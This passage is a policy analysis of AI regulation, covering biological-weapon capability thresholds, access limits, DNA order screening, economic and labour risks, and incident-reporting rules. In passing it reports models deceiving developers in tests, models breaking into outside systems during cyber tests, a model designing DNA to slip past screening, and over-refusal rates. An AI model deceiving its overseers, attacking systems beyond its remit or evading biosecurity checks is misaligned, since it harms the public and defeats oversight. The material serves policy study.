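Companies have had to set thresholds without waiting for better trials. Anthropic has two, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report it published with that model, defines them in terms of who receives the help:

- *CB-1* means that a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
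- *CB-2* means that a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, so it treats the model as if it does and applies the corresponding safeguards. This is a sensible way to handle a borderline result. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a virology test that includes images, compared with an expert average of 22%, but the Boston trial shows that such a score may mean little for a beginner.

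CB-2 is harder to judge. In one exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired someone skilled at using AI with a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. That looks like evidence that the model can replace scarce expertise, but five teams is a very small sample and none had to carry out its plan.

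However, experts who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with Mythos 5.1 gave its help in biology a median score of 2 out of 4, and none has yet rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist. The model rarely produced new ideas, guessed at some figures and made errors of scale. People who knew enough to challenge it caught these mistakes, while others carried them forward. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2. Expert scores depend heavily on the judge, though. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero.

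Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, likewise treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the same weaknesses.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' plans without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Each model is a little better than the one before, and at some point a user may work around the weaknesses that have kept the models below CB-2.

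Mowshowitz also asks what score would have been high enough, and a regulator could require every developer to answer that before testing. If Anthropic had said beforehand that a feasibility score of 6 would meet the threshold, outsiders could see that 3 was well below it. As it is, they cannot tell whether 15 days is close to the limit. Setting a threshold in advance would not help predict a sudden jump, but it would make it harder for a developer to dismiss one.

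Anthropic has also updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). The older wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new threshold is met only if a model can replace a world-leading specialist, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new test seems harder to meet, because a model could give a competent team a lot of help without replacing the best specialist. FRONTIER would let large developers choose their own thresholds, and a change like this is a good reason for Congress to set at least a minimum definition.

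Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the CB-2 decision depends heavily on tests run with people. Another company or a government could not repeat these as easily as automated tests.

### Choosing who carries the duty

A threshold on the model is one way to control biological risk. A government could also restrict the data that developers train on, limit who can use a model's biological abilities, or require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. The table applies each option to the protein model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations.

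| Duty applies to | Would it cover the protein model? | Main weakness | Cost to vaccine and drug research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Yes, if the law counts biological training separately | Cannot recall a model that people have downloaded | Paperwork for university laboratories |
| Training data | Only if the developer needs the restricted data | Many people already have copies of public databases | High for researchers who study viruses |
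| Access to the model | Only while the developer controls access | Does not affect downloaded copies | Refused questions and time spent on verification |
| DNA synthesis companies | Yes, when someone orders DNA based on its output | Misses disguised sequences and attacks that need no ordered DNA | Checks and delays on some legitimate orders |

#### Models and their training data

Officials would mainly learn from developers' reports who is building what. Most biological sequence models in Epoch AI's survey were free to download, so requiring developers to protect the weights would have done little once they were public. A vaccine laboratory could reasonably fill in a short form, but it could not afford the outside audits that the frontier laws require of the largest companies. If the compute used in this field is still growing quickly, a threshold fixed at 10^23 operations would cover more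 and more ordinary research. Regulators would need to revise it regularly or also ask whether the training data includes dangerous pathogens.

Data controls can be much narrower. In UniProtKB, a major protein database, about 2% of the 252 million entries come from viruses, and only some of those viruses cause disease. A restriction on new, detailed data about the most dangerous pathogens would therefore not affect most drug research. The American government has some leverage because, as CSET points out, it owns, partly funds or supports many of the largest databases. But vaccine developers are among those who most need data on dangerous viruses, and a restriction cannot remove data that is already public. Executive Order 14110 reasonably commissioned a study of these risks before imposing any such limit.

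#### Access to a model

Anthropic already controls access by offering one underlying model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). There is some evidence that people try to get round such limits, as Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases support checking who users are, though they do not show that anyone came close to making a weapon.

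Thresholds for biological risk are difficult to set because nearly all the people asking about biology are harmless. Suppose 100,000 researchers and 10 attackers use a model. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 5% of the researchers would stop 9 attackers and 5,000 researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar riskier work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If wrongful blocks in the example fell by the same proportion, 750 researchers would still be blocked.

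A regulator can measure both how often a model answers dangerous questions and how often it refuses harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses 542 questions, divided into topics that models should refuse to discuss, topics for verified researchers and topics for everyone. Between early October and early November, one Anthropic model's answer rate on the harmless questions rose from about 37% to about 57%. Safeguards can evidently change a great deal after release, so a test on launch day is not enough. A law that penalised only dangerous answers would push developers to make their models refuse too much. Legislation should require developers to report both rates, and should set a time limit for deciding whether a researcher qualifies for fuller access.

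#### Companies that make DNA

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it from a sequence the customer sends. These companies can screen orders by comparing the sequence with known dangerous ones and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Unlike a compute threshold, screening applies whether the design came from an American model, a foreign one, a downloaded one or no model at all.

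Executive Order 14110 used federal research funding to encourage DNA companies to screen their orders. It required the White House science office to write a screening framework, and agencies that fund life-science research then had to make their grant recipients buy from companies that followed it. A private laboratory with no federal funding could still have bought from companies that didn't. Covering every order from an American supplier would require a law that applied to the suppliers, and foreign suppliers would remain a problem.

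AI could also weaken the screening. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA that would pass suppliers' checks and still work. The model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores predict whether a design would work in reality. It still concludes that its models can get past some screening criteria, though not reliably. Suppliers therefore need to look for sequences that would function like a dangerous one, as well as close matches. The 2023 order usefully required the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests for the screening systems and report on the results every year.

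Mandatory DNA screening should come first among the four options because it would work even if officials did not know the model existed. It should also burden researchers less than broad limits on data or on what they can ask a model, since most orders don't involve dangerous pathogens. Vaccine developers would face the most checks, but a supplier could verify a laboratory once and then approve its routine orders quickly. Screening would not stop a general-purpose model from guiding someone through work that needs no ordered DNA, so the strongest general models would still need capability tests and limits on access. A short report would be enough for the small protein model unless the developer's answers gave officials a reason to investigate further.

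## Setting a threshold for economic risk

AI can harm an economy in three ways. A single incident, such as a cyberattack on a payment network, can destroy property or drain accounts. A model that many firms rely on can fail and halt work at all of them at once. Even without an accident, employers can hire fewer people because AI does part of the job. Legislators have mostly written their thresholds for single incidents.

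| Economic harm | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Act (EU) | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from one incident | Yes, above $1 billion in property damage | Yes, if the effect on the EU market is significant | Only through a model's cyber skills |
| Many firms depending on one model | Not as such | Partly, by counting business users | No |
| Job loss across many employers | No | Arguably, as a harm to "society as a whole" | No |

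### Damage from one incident

The FRONTIER bill from the U.S. House of Representatives defines property to include intangible property, so stolen trade secrets or digital currency could count towards the $1 billion, as well as wrecked machinery. It also excludes lost share value, which is sensible because share prices can fall on a rumour. Even after a real attack, part of the fall reflects repair costs, which would be counted twice if lost share value were included.

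The bill is less clear about lost business. Suppose a model acting without supervision attacks a payment company, steals $300 million and ruins systems worth $200 million. Shops that cannot take card payments lose $2 billion in sales. The theft and ruined systems total $500 million, half the limit. Adding the lost sales would put the total well past the limit, but they may not qualify as property. Congress should specify whether lost income counts, because in a case like this it matters more than the exact dollar limit.

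### When many firms depend on one model

A model outage can also cause heavy losses. If a faulty update stopped a model from working, every firm that relied on it would have to manage without it until the developer fixed the problem. FRONTIER would probably not cover this, because an ordinary outage involves no weapon, crime or escape from control.

The EU AI Act's test of 10,000 registered business users comes closer, but the number of users doesn't measure how much they need the model. The figures below are invented.

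| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 20,000 small businesses | 50 banks |
| Main use | Drafting emails | Approving payments |
| Loss per user per day without it | $500 | $5 million |
| Time needed to switch to a substitute | 1 day | 10 days |
| Total loss | $10 million | $2.5 billion |

Losing Model B would cost 250 times as much as losing Model A, even though Model A is well above the EU's figure for business users and Model B is far below it. A threshold for dependence therefore needs to account for what firms use the model for and how quickly they could replace it.

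Financial regulators have started to look for such measures. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests indicators of how critical an AI service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily users could replace it. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently making limited use of it in critical functions. It warned that wider use could make them dependent on a few suppliers.

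Some of this dependence is hard to see. A bank might keep a second model as a backup without realising that both run on the same cloud service. It might also buy software from a company that relies on a model the bank has never heard of. The Board finds that the markets for specialised chips and cloud computing are highly concentrated, and that some technology companies supply both the models and the infrastructure they run on. A threshold applied to each model separately would not account for a cloud failure that disabled several at once.

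Firms that use the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. If many investment funds asked one model how to respond to bad news, they might all sell the same shares. The Board cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings, which suggests that some investors already relied on ChatGPT. However, the Board cautions that the methods for linking market movements to AI are unproven in this setting.

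Regulators know little about how large these risks are. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on AI adoption, but they defined AI differently, and firms could usually choose whether to answer. Only a few asked how critical the AI applications were.

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 gives the Treasury a leading role, mainly in cyber defence. The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Treasury also helps design the review of covered frontier models, but a model that was poor at hacking would not be reviewed, even if half the country's banks used it to approve payments.

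Banks and infrastructure operators can report their dependence on AI better than developers can, because a developer may not know how its customers use a model. A regulator could ask each large bank which critical functions use AI, which model and cloud service each one needs, and how long a replacement would take. It could then combine the answers to estimate how many payments depend on each model. If too many depended on one model, regardless of its training compute, the regulator could require the banks to keep a substitute ready and test it.

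### What bank supervision shows about size thresholds

American bank regulators have long used size to decide which banks could hurt everyone else if they failed. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress directed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to groups with as little as $100 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had about $209 billion in assets, more than four times the old threshold but below the new one.

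Silicon Valley Bank was fragile because it held bonds that lost value as interest rates rose and its depositors had good reason to leave quickly, not because of its size. Fortune (2023) reported that nearly 90% of deposits there and at Signature Bank, which failed soon afterwards, exceeded the $250,000 that federal insurance covers. Although Silicon Valley Bank was below the main threshold, it turned out to be important enough that the government backed all the deposits there and at Signature, at an expected cost of $20 billion to the insurance fund.

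The Federal Reserve's review of the failure compared the rules that applied to the bank with those it would have faced without the 2018 law and the rule changes that followed.

| | Rules that applied | Rules without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requirement to hold enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis | Not yet in force for this bank | In force; the bank would have been about $14 billion short in February 2023 |
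| First stress test by supervisors | 2024 | 2020 |
| Unrealised losses on bonds available for sale | Left out of capital | Counted, cutting the main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% at the end of 2022 |

The old liquidity requirement covered firms with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. Silicon Valley Bank passed the foreign-exposure threshold in 2020, so the second measure would have caught a bank that the size test missed. The review adds that the bank might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the rule if it had stayed in place, which is a risk with any published threshold.

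The bank's history also shows that a power to bring smaller firms under stricter rules achieves little if officials use it sparingly. The Federal Reserve could apply stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, but its 2019 rules put banks like this one in the least strict of four categories. AI laws use a similar safeguard. For example, the European Commission can designate AI models below its compute threshold.

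Transition periods are another weak point. In December 2022 the bank's short-term funding crossed the threshold for a reduced version of the liquidity requirement, but the bank had until October 2023 to comply and failed seven months before then. Long transition periods would be even riskier for AI developers, which can grow faster than banks. FRONTIER's July text is better in this respect because, after the law's first year, it would give a newly large developer only 90 days to publish its safety framework.

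#### The dispute over the cause

Officials and their critics disagree about how much the higher threshold mattered. The Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It then blamed its own supervisors, who did not fully appreciate the bank's weaknesses and did too little about the ones they found. The review also concluded that a change in supervisory policy had lowered standards and impeded supervision. Bank Reg Blog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* counts this among the review's most interesting conclusions, but also its vaguest.

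American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepts that managers and supervisors failed, but it names inflation and the Federal Reserve's tightening as the third cause instead of the 2018 law. Both explanations can be true, because higher interest rates reduced the value of the bonds and stricter rules might have forced the bank to prepare for that. Even the Federal Reserve said that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made it more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Michael Barr, who led the review, still planned to re-examine the rules for banks with $100 billion or more (Sagalow, 2023).

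The case is good evidence that a size threshold can miss a dangerous firm, but it does not show that $50 billion was the right figure, because we cannot tell from one failure what the stricter rules cost the many banks that never got into trouble. It is also an imperfect guide to AI, because bank supervisors had an agreed way to calculate a shortage of liquid assets, and nobody has an equivalent for dependence on a model. Until one exists, AI regulators could use size to decide which developers and customers to question, and base heavier duties on what they learn about critical uses and substitutes.

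### Why job loss does not fit a model threshold

Suppose 5,000 accounting firms each leave ten jobs unfilled because AI now does some of the work. That is 50,000 fewer jobs, but no firm has dismissed anyone and there is no incident to report. Many of the firms probably use several models, so nobody could say which one caused the loss. Delaying one model would do little to prevent this if competing models could do the same work.

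Tests before release cannot predict a model's total effect on jobs. They can show that a model is able to prepare a tax return, but the effect on jobs also depends on the model's price, how many firms adopt it and whether cheaper tax returns attract more customers.

The same technology can also affect employers differently. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared employment at Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen about 11% below trend, relative to similar firms that did not use AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, where employment fell about 15% below trend, while employment at larger adopters stayed on trend. The smaller firms mostly cut hiring instead of laying people off. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the fall, because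 a firm's wider strategy could explain both its use of AI and its hiring.

American data from the corporate-card company Ramp suggest the opposite. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that among more than 21,000 firms, those that spent heavily on AI increased their workforce by about 10% over two years. Entry-level jobs at these firms grew by 12%. But these firms were already larger and growing faster than the others, so some of that growth might have happened without AI.

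#### What the wider evidence shows

Studies of whole countries have found no broad loss of jobs so far, but several find fewer openings for young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring and remained when technology firms were excluded. But it shrank after accounting for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI, so the paper presents the gap as an early warning, not as proof that AI caused it.

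European evidence is similar. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. An indicator from Germany's ifo Institute, described in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), shows falling employment among people starting careers in exposed occupations, while overall employment is stable.

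*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. This does not necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment.

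### Making employers report the effect on jobs

Several legislatures have put the reporting duty on employers because the harm shows up there. Most have added it to the notices that American employers must already file before a mass layoff.

| Measure | Status | What employers must report |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | In use since 2025 | Whether layoffs are related to AI |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In effect since October 2026 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other new technology |
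| California SB 951 | Signed 30 September 2026; starts in 2027 | Which job functions AI will take over |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed in June 2026; awaiting the governor's signature in late August | Yearly effects of AI on hiring and business practices |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (US) | Senate bill of November 2025; House version of June 2026 | Quarterly layoffs, unfilled jobs, hiring and retraining due to AI |
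| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (US) | Senate bill of December 2025; hearing in July 2026 | Whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff |

New York's experience is discouraging. No employer has cited AI in a layoff notice in the year since the state began asking, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026 up to November, 21% of all the cuts it recorded. That count is national, but it would be surprising if none of those cuts were in New York. Employers may be reluctant to cite AI on an official form, or too ready to blame it when explaining cuts to investors. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the form needs clear guidance on what counts and whether employers must answer.

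California's more specific rule applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", according to GovBuddy's *SB 951*, and the state must publish a summary every quarter. "Substantial" is still open to interpretation. If a company cuts 100 jobs because sales have fallen and then uses AI to manage with a smaller staff, it could honestly attribute the cuts to either falling sales or AI. The law leaves the existing size thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

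Layoff notices also miss most of the effect that researchers have found. A Danish-style firm with 60 workers that fell 15% below its trend would have nine fewer employees, probably because it had not replaced people who left. An earlier version of the California bill would have captured some of this reduction. It required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI, according to a California Assembly analysis. GovBuddy's summary of the amended bill mentions only layoffs, relocations and terminations.

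Two of the proposals that are not yet law would do better. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would cover jobs left unfilled because of AI as well as layoffs, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. But it would apply to federal agencies and large companies, and the Danish losses were at small ones. New York's proposed yearly reporting requirement would include smaller companies because it would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

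Asking employers why they cut jobs may be less useful than asking whether they use AI and then checking their payrolls. At the July hearing on the PREPARE bill, the economist Liya Palagashvili recommended linking business surveys to hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). The Danish study did this, which was possible only because Denmark records every wage payment monthly and kept asking firms about AI in 2022, when the EU's statistics office dropped the questions. When Bonin and colleagues tried the same analysis with annual company accounts, the results were too imprecise to distinguish an 8% fall from a 5% rise. The AI questions that the PREPARE bill would add to federal surveys are probably more valuable than its layoff disclosure.

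A government can also set a threshold on the harm itself. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would allow up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefits, up from 26 now, once the unemployment rate reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible for the unemployment or identify a model. But a national trigger of 8.5% would come too late for young workers shut out of a few occupations, so a government could base a separate trigger for retraining aid on employment in those occupations.

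## Deciding what must be reported and when

A threshold sets which models a law covers, but the law must also specify when their developers report. A model usually exists for months before the public sees it. The table shows what a government could learn at each point. It includes the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June.

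| Point in the model's life | What officials could learn | Rules in force | Proposed federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, who owns the developer | EU: notify the Commission | FRONTIER: large developers register |
| During training | Early test results, changes of plan | EU: notify if the plan grows past the threshold | AI Incident Reporting Act: report dangerous capabilities |
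| First internal use | What staff use the model for, and the risks | California: periodic risk summaries | FRONTIER: periodic risk summaries |
| Release | Test results, intended uses, restrictions | California: public report; EU code: report to the Commission | FRONTIER: public report |
| Major modification | What changed and whether risk rose | California: new public report; EU code: updated report | FRONTIER: new public report |
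| Incident | What went wrong | California and EU: incident report | Both bills: incident report |

### Before and during training

An AI provider in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training starts. If a company commits on 1 March to a run of 3 × 10^25 operations that starts in May, it should notify by 15 March. Under the EU's code of practice, it then has four weeks to complete its safety framework.

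American officials get no such warning. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule for developers and cloud providers in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). According to Insurance Journal, the rule would have covered development activity, cybersecurity and red-team test results. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order behind it.

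The July text of FRONTIER would require large developers to register and to name their owners, including anyone with 5% of a privately held company. The registration form has no questions about the model in training. Adding the expected compute and finish date would take a developer very little work, since it needs both figures to plan the run.

Moran's bill is the only American proposal in the table that could require a report on a model still in training. The Commerce Secretary would set the thresholds that determine which models the bill covers. A developer would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that a covered model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The duty depends on what the developer knows, so a company that runs no tests during training would have little to report.

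### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's strongest model is often available only to its staff, like the three unreleased models in Anthropic's December figures. It may also have more access to the company's systems than any public product.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. FRONTIER also sets a three-month interval, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to a different schedule. Illinois will also require regular summaries, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

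None of these duties begins when a developer starts using a model internally. If staff began using a model on 2 January, the day after a quarterly summary, officials might not read about it until April. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February, the best model by then could handle cyber tasks about 56% longer than in January. The EU's code doesn't cover this period of internal use, because it ties the model report to placing a model on the EU market.

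It would be better to require a short notice when extensive internal use begins than at the first prompt, since developers try out many unfinished versions. SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively internally" but doesn't define the phrase. A regulator could define it as the point when people outside the testing team rely on the model, or when the model can run code on company systems without a person approving each step.

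### AI that helps to build AI

If AI does more of the work of AI research, new models could arrive faster than officials can revise their thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) identifies the full automation of AI research as a challenge California will need to address beyond SB 53.

In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group had described such a duty in detail in August. The timetable in its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) is based on US securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and report major events in between. AI developers would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business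 days of discovering a material change in how much of their research is done by AI. The duty would apply to companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

The main measure would be the share of computing power used by AI systems working on their own, which an examiner could check against the developer's records. Developers' estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI replaced, would only supplement this measure. Developers would also report what share of the AI's output people reviewed, and whether the reviewers had enough time and information to judge it.

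Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's training code in one quarter, and people check 2,000 of them. In the next quarter the agents make 100,000 changes and people check 4,000. The company could truthfully say it had doubled its human review, but the share that nobody checked would have risen from 80% to 96%.

These measures may understate the importance of a single good idea from an AI system, which could matter more than weeks of routine experiments that use far more compute. Regulators would also have to define a "material change", which is difficult when automation grows gradually. The quarterly report would reduce this problem, because officials would see the trend even if no single change seemed large enough to report.

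Moran's bill would require a report when a covered model shows that it can materially speed up AI research in ways that could have serious implications for national security or public safety. But the ability counts only if the model shows it "when unprompted". Congress should remove those two words because researchers normally tell the model what to work on, so a literal reading would exclude most of the research that the clause seems meant to cover.

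### Release and later changes

SB 53 requires only large developers to summarize their risk assessments in a model's transparency report and to explain how much outside evaluators were involved. FRONTIER's July text would require risk information from smaller frontier developers too. Both allow developers to publish this information at release, which leaves officials no time to act on it before release. The EU's code requires developers to send the Commission a model report, including their reasons for considering the risk acceptable, before the model goes on the market.

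FRONTIER makes an exception for confidential releases, such as early access for a security agency. The developer could delay the public report until a wider release if it gave the Under Secretary a copy by the start of the confidential release.

Both American texts require a new report after a substantial modification, but FRONTIER's definition is nearly circular because a change is substantial if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. Each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides that. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. These should cover any loosening of safeguards on dangerous subjects. They should also cover new weights, since a later version of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the first could not. An update that only changes a chatbot's tone should not need a report.

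### What counts as an incident

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and deception of the developer. Unauthorised access to the weights alone qualifies as the first kind. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

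*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, points out that three of the four require no harm. California's list is similar, but theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists this narrowing among legislators' changes to the bill. An Illinois General Assembly text of SB 315 from before final passage has the same condition for stolen weights.

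| Case | FRONTIER (July text) | SB 53 | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the weights and nobody is hurt | Report | No report | Report |
| A thief comes close but never reaches the weights | No report | No report | Report if the attempt had a credible chance |
| A model helps plan a nerve-agent attack, but police happen to arrest the planner | No report | No report | Report if the risk was serious |
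| A model deceives its developer only in a test designed to provoke deception | No report | No report | Report if it is likely to behave similarly in real use |

California's definition works worst for stolen models, because a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to hide the theft and years might pass before anyone was hurt. Officials need to know within days, while investigators can still trace the thief. FRONTIER would require reporting that quickly, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Sam McCandlish's figures, that would exclude thefts of most Claude models released in 2026.

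Moran's bill would require a developer to report a near miss if luck or a third party prevented a serious incident, but not if the developer's own safeguards did. This sensibly keeps routine refusals out of the reports, because a filter may block thousands of requests a day. But it could also leave out a case in which four safeguards failed and the fifth worked. Officials would learn more from that case than from most successful refusals, so the rule should cover it.

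Deception in a test is harder to write a reporting rule for. If every instance were reportable, a company that tested thoroughly would file reports constantly and might decide to test less. FRONTIER avoids this by excluding any test designed to provoke deception, even if the result suggests that the model would deceive people in ordinary use. Moran's exclusion is better because it is narrower, although developers would have to judge whether the behaviour would carry over to ordinary use. FRONTIER also covers only deception of the developer, so a developer might not have to report a model that misled an outside evaluator.

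None of the definitions makes clear whether developers must report incidents like this summer's cyber tests, in which models broke into real outside systems. FRONTIER does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that the model was following instructions and that staff could have switched it off. A regulator could reply that a model attacking strangers' computers is not under control. Under SB 53, this dispute would arise only if someone was injured. Ziosi expects such incidents to become more frequent and wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious ones. A simple fix would be to require developers to report any unauthorised entry into an outside system, whatever the model's instructions were.

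### How quickly developers must report

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | The model crosses 10^25, or the provider learns that it will | 2 weeks |
| EU code, serious incident | The developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
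| SB 53 (California) | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The developer knows or reasonably believes that it happened | 7 days |

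The AI Act requires serious-incident reports "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines. California, Illinois and FRONTIER shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a security team becomes fairly sure on a Wednesday that someone has copied a model's weights, but needs three more weeks to prove it. FRONTIER's deadline would fall on Saturday. If a 15-day deadline started only once the team had proof, the report could arrive five weeks after that Wednesday.

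A fast report will be incomplete, so the first one should be short. Moran's bill and the EU's code both require updates as the developer learns more. California's SB 53 makes updates optional, and the first report needs only the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. That is about right for a report due within 72 hours, but a final report should also explain the cause and which safeguards failed.

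A single theft could require reports to several governments on different dates. SB 53 partly solves this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Other states could do the same, as long as the federal agency shared the reports with them.

### Who gets to read the reports

Most of the laws make information about released models public and keep incidents and internal use confidential. Publishing how a model escaped its controls could help someone repeat the escape, and a company that expects bad publicity may describe an accident as vaguely as the law allows. But secrecy prevents other developers from learning from accidents and outsiders from noticing when officials ignore a warning. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*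 compares AI with banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, also supports disclosure, calling mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Moran's bill does the most to encourage developers to report candidly. It exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests and bars courts from using them as evidence against the developer that filed them. Governments could still act on a report to prevent a risk to public safety, but they could not use it "to regulate" the developer. That phrase should be narrowed, because if three reports revealed the same weakness in a company's safeguards, the company could argue that officials may not use those reports to demand better safeguards.

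#### Redactions and trade secrets

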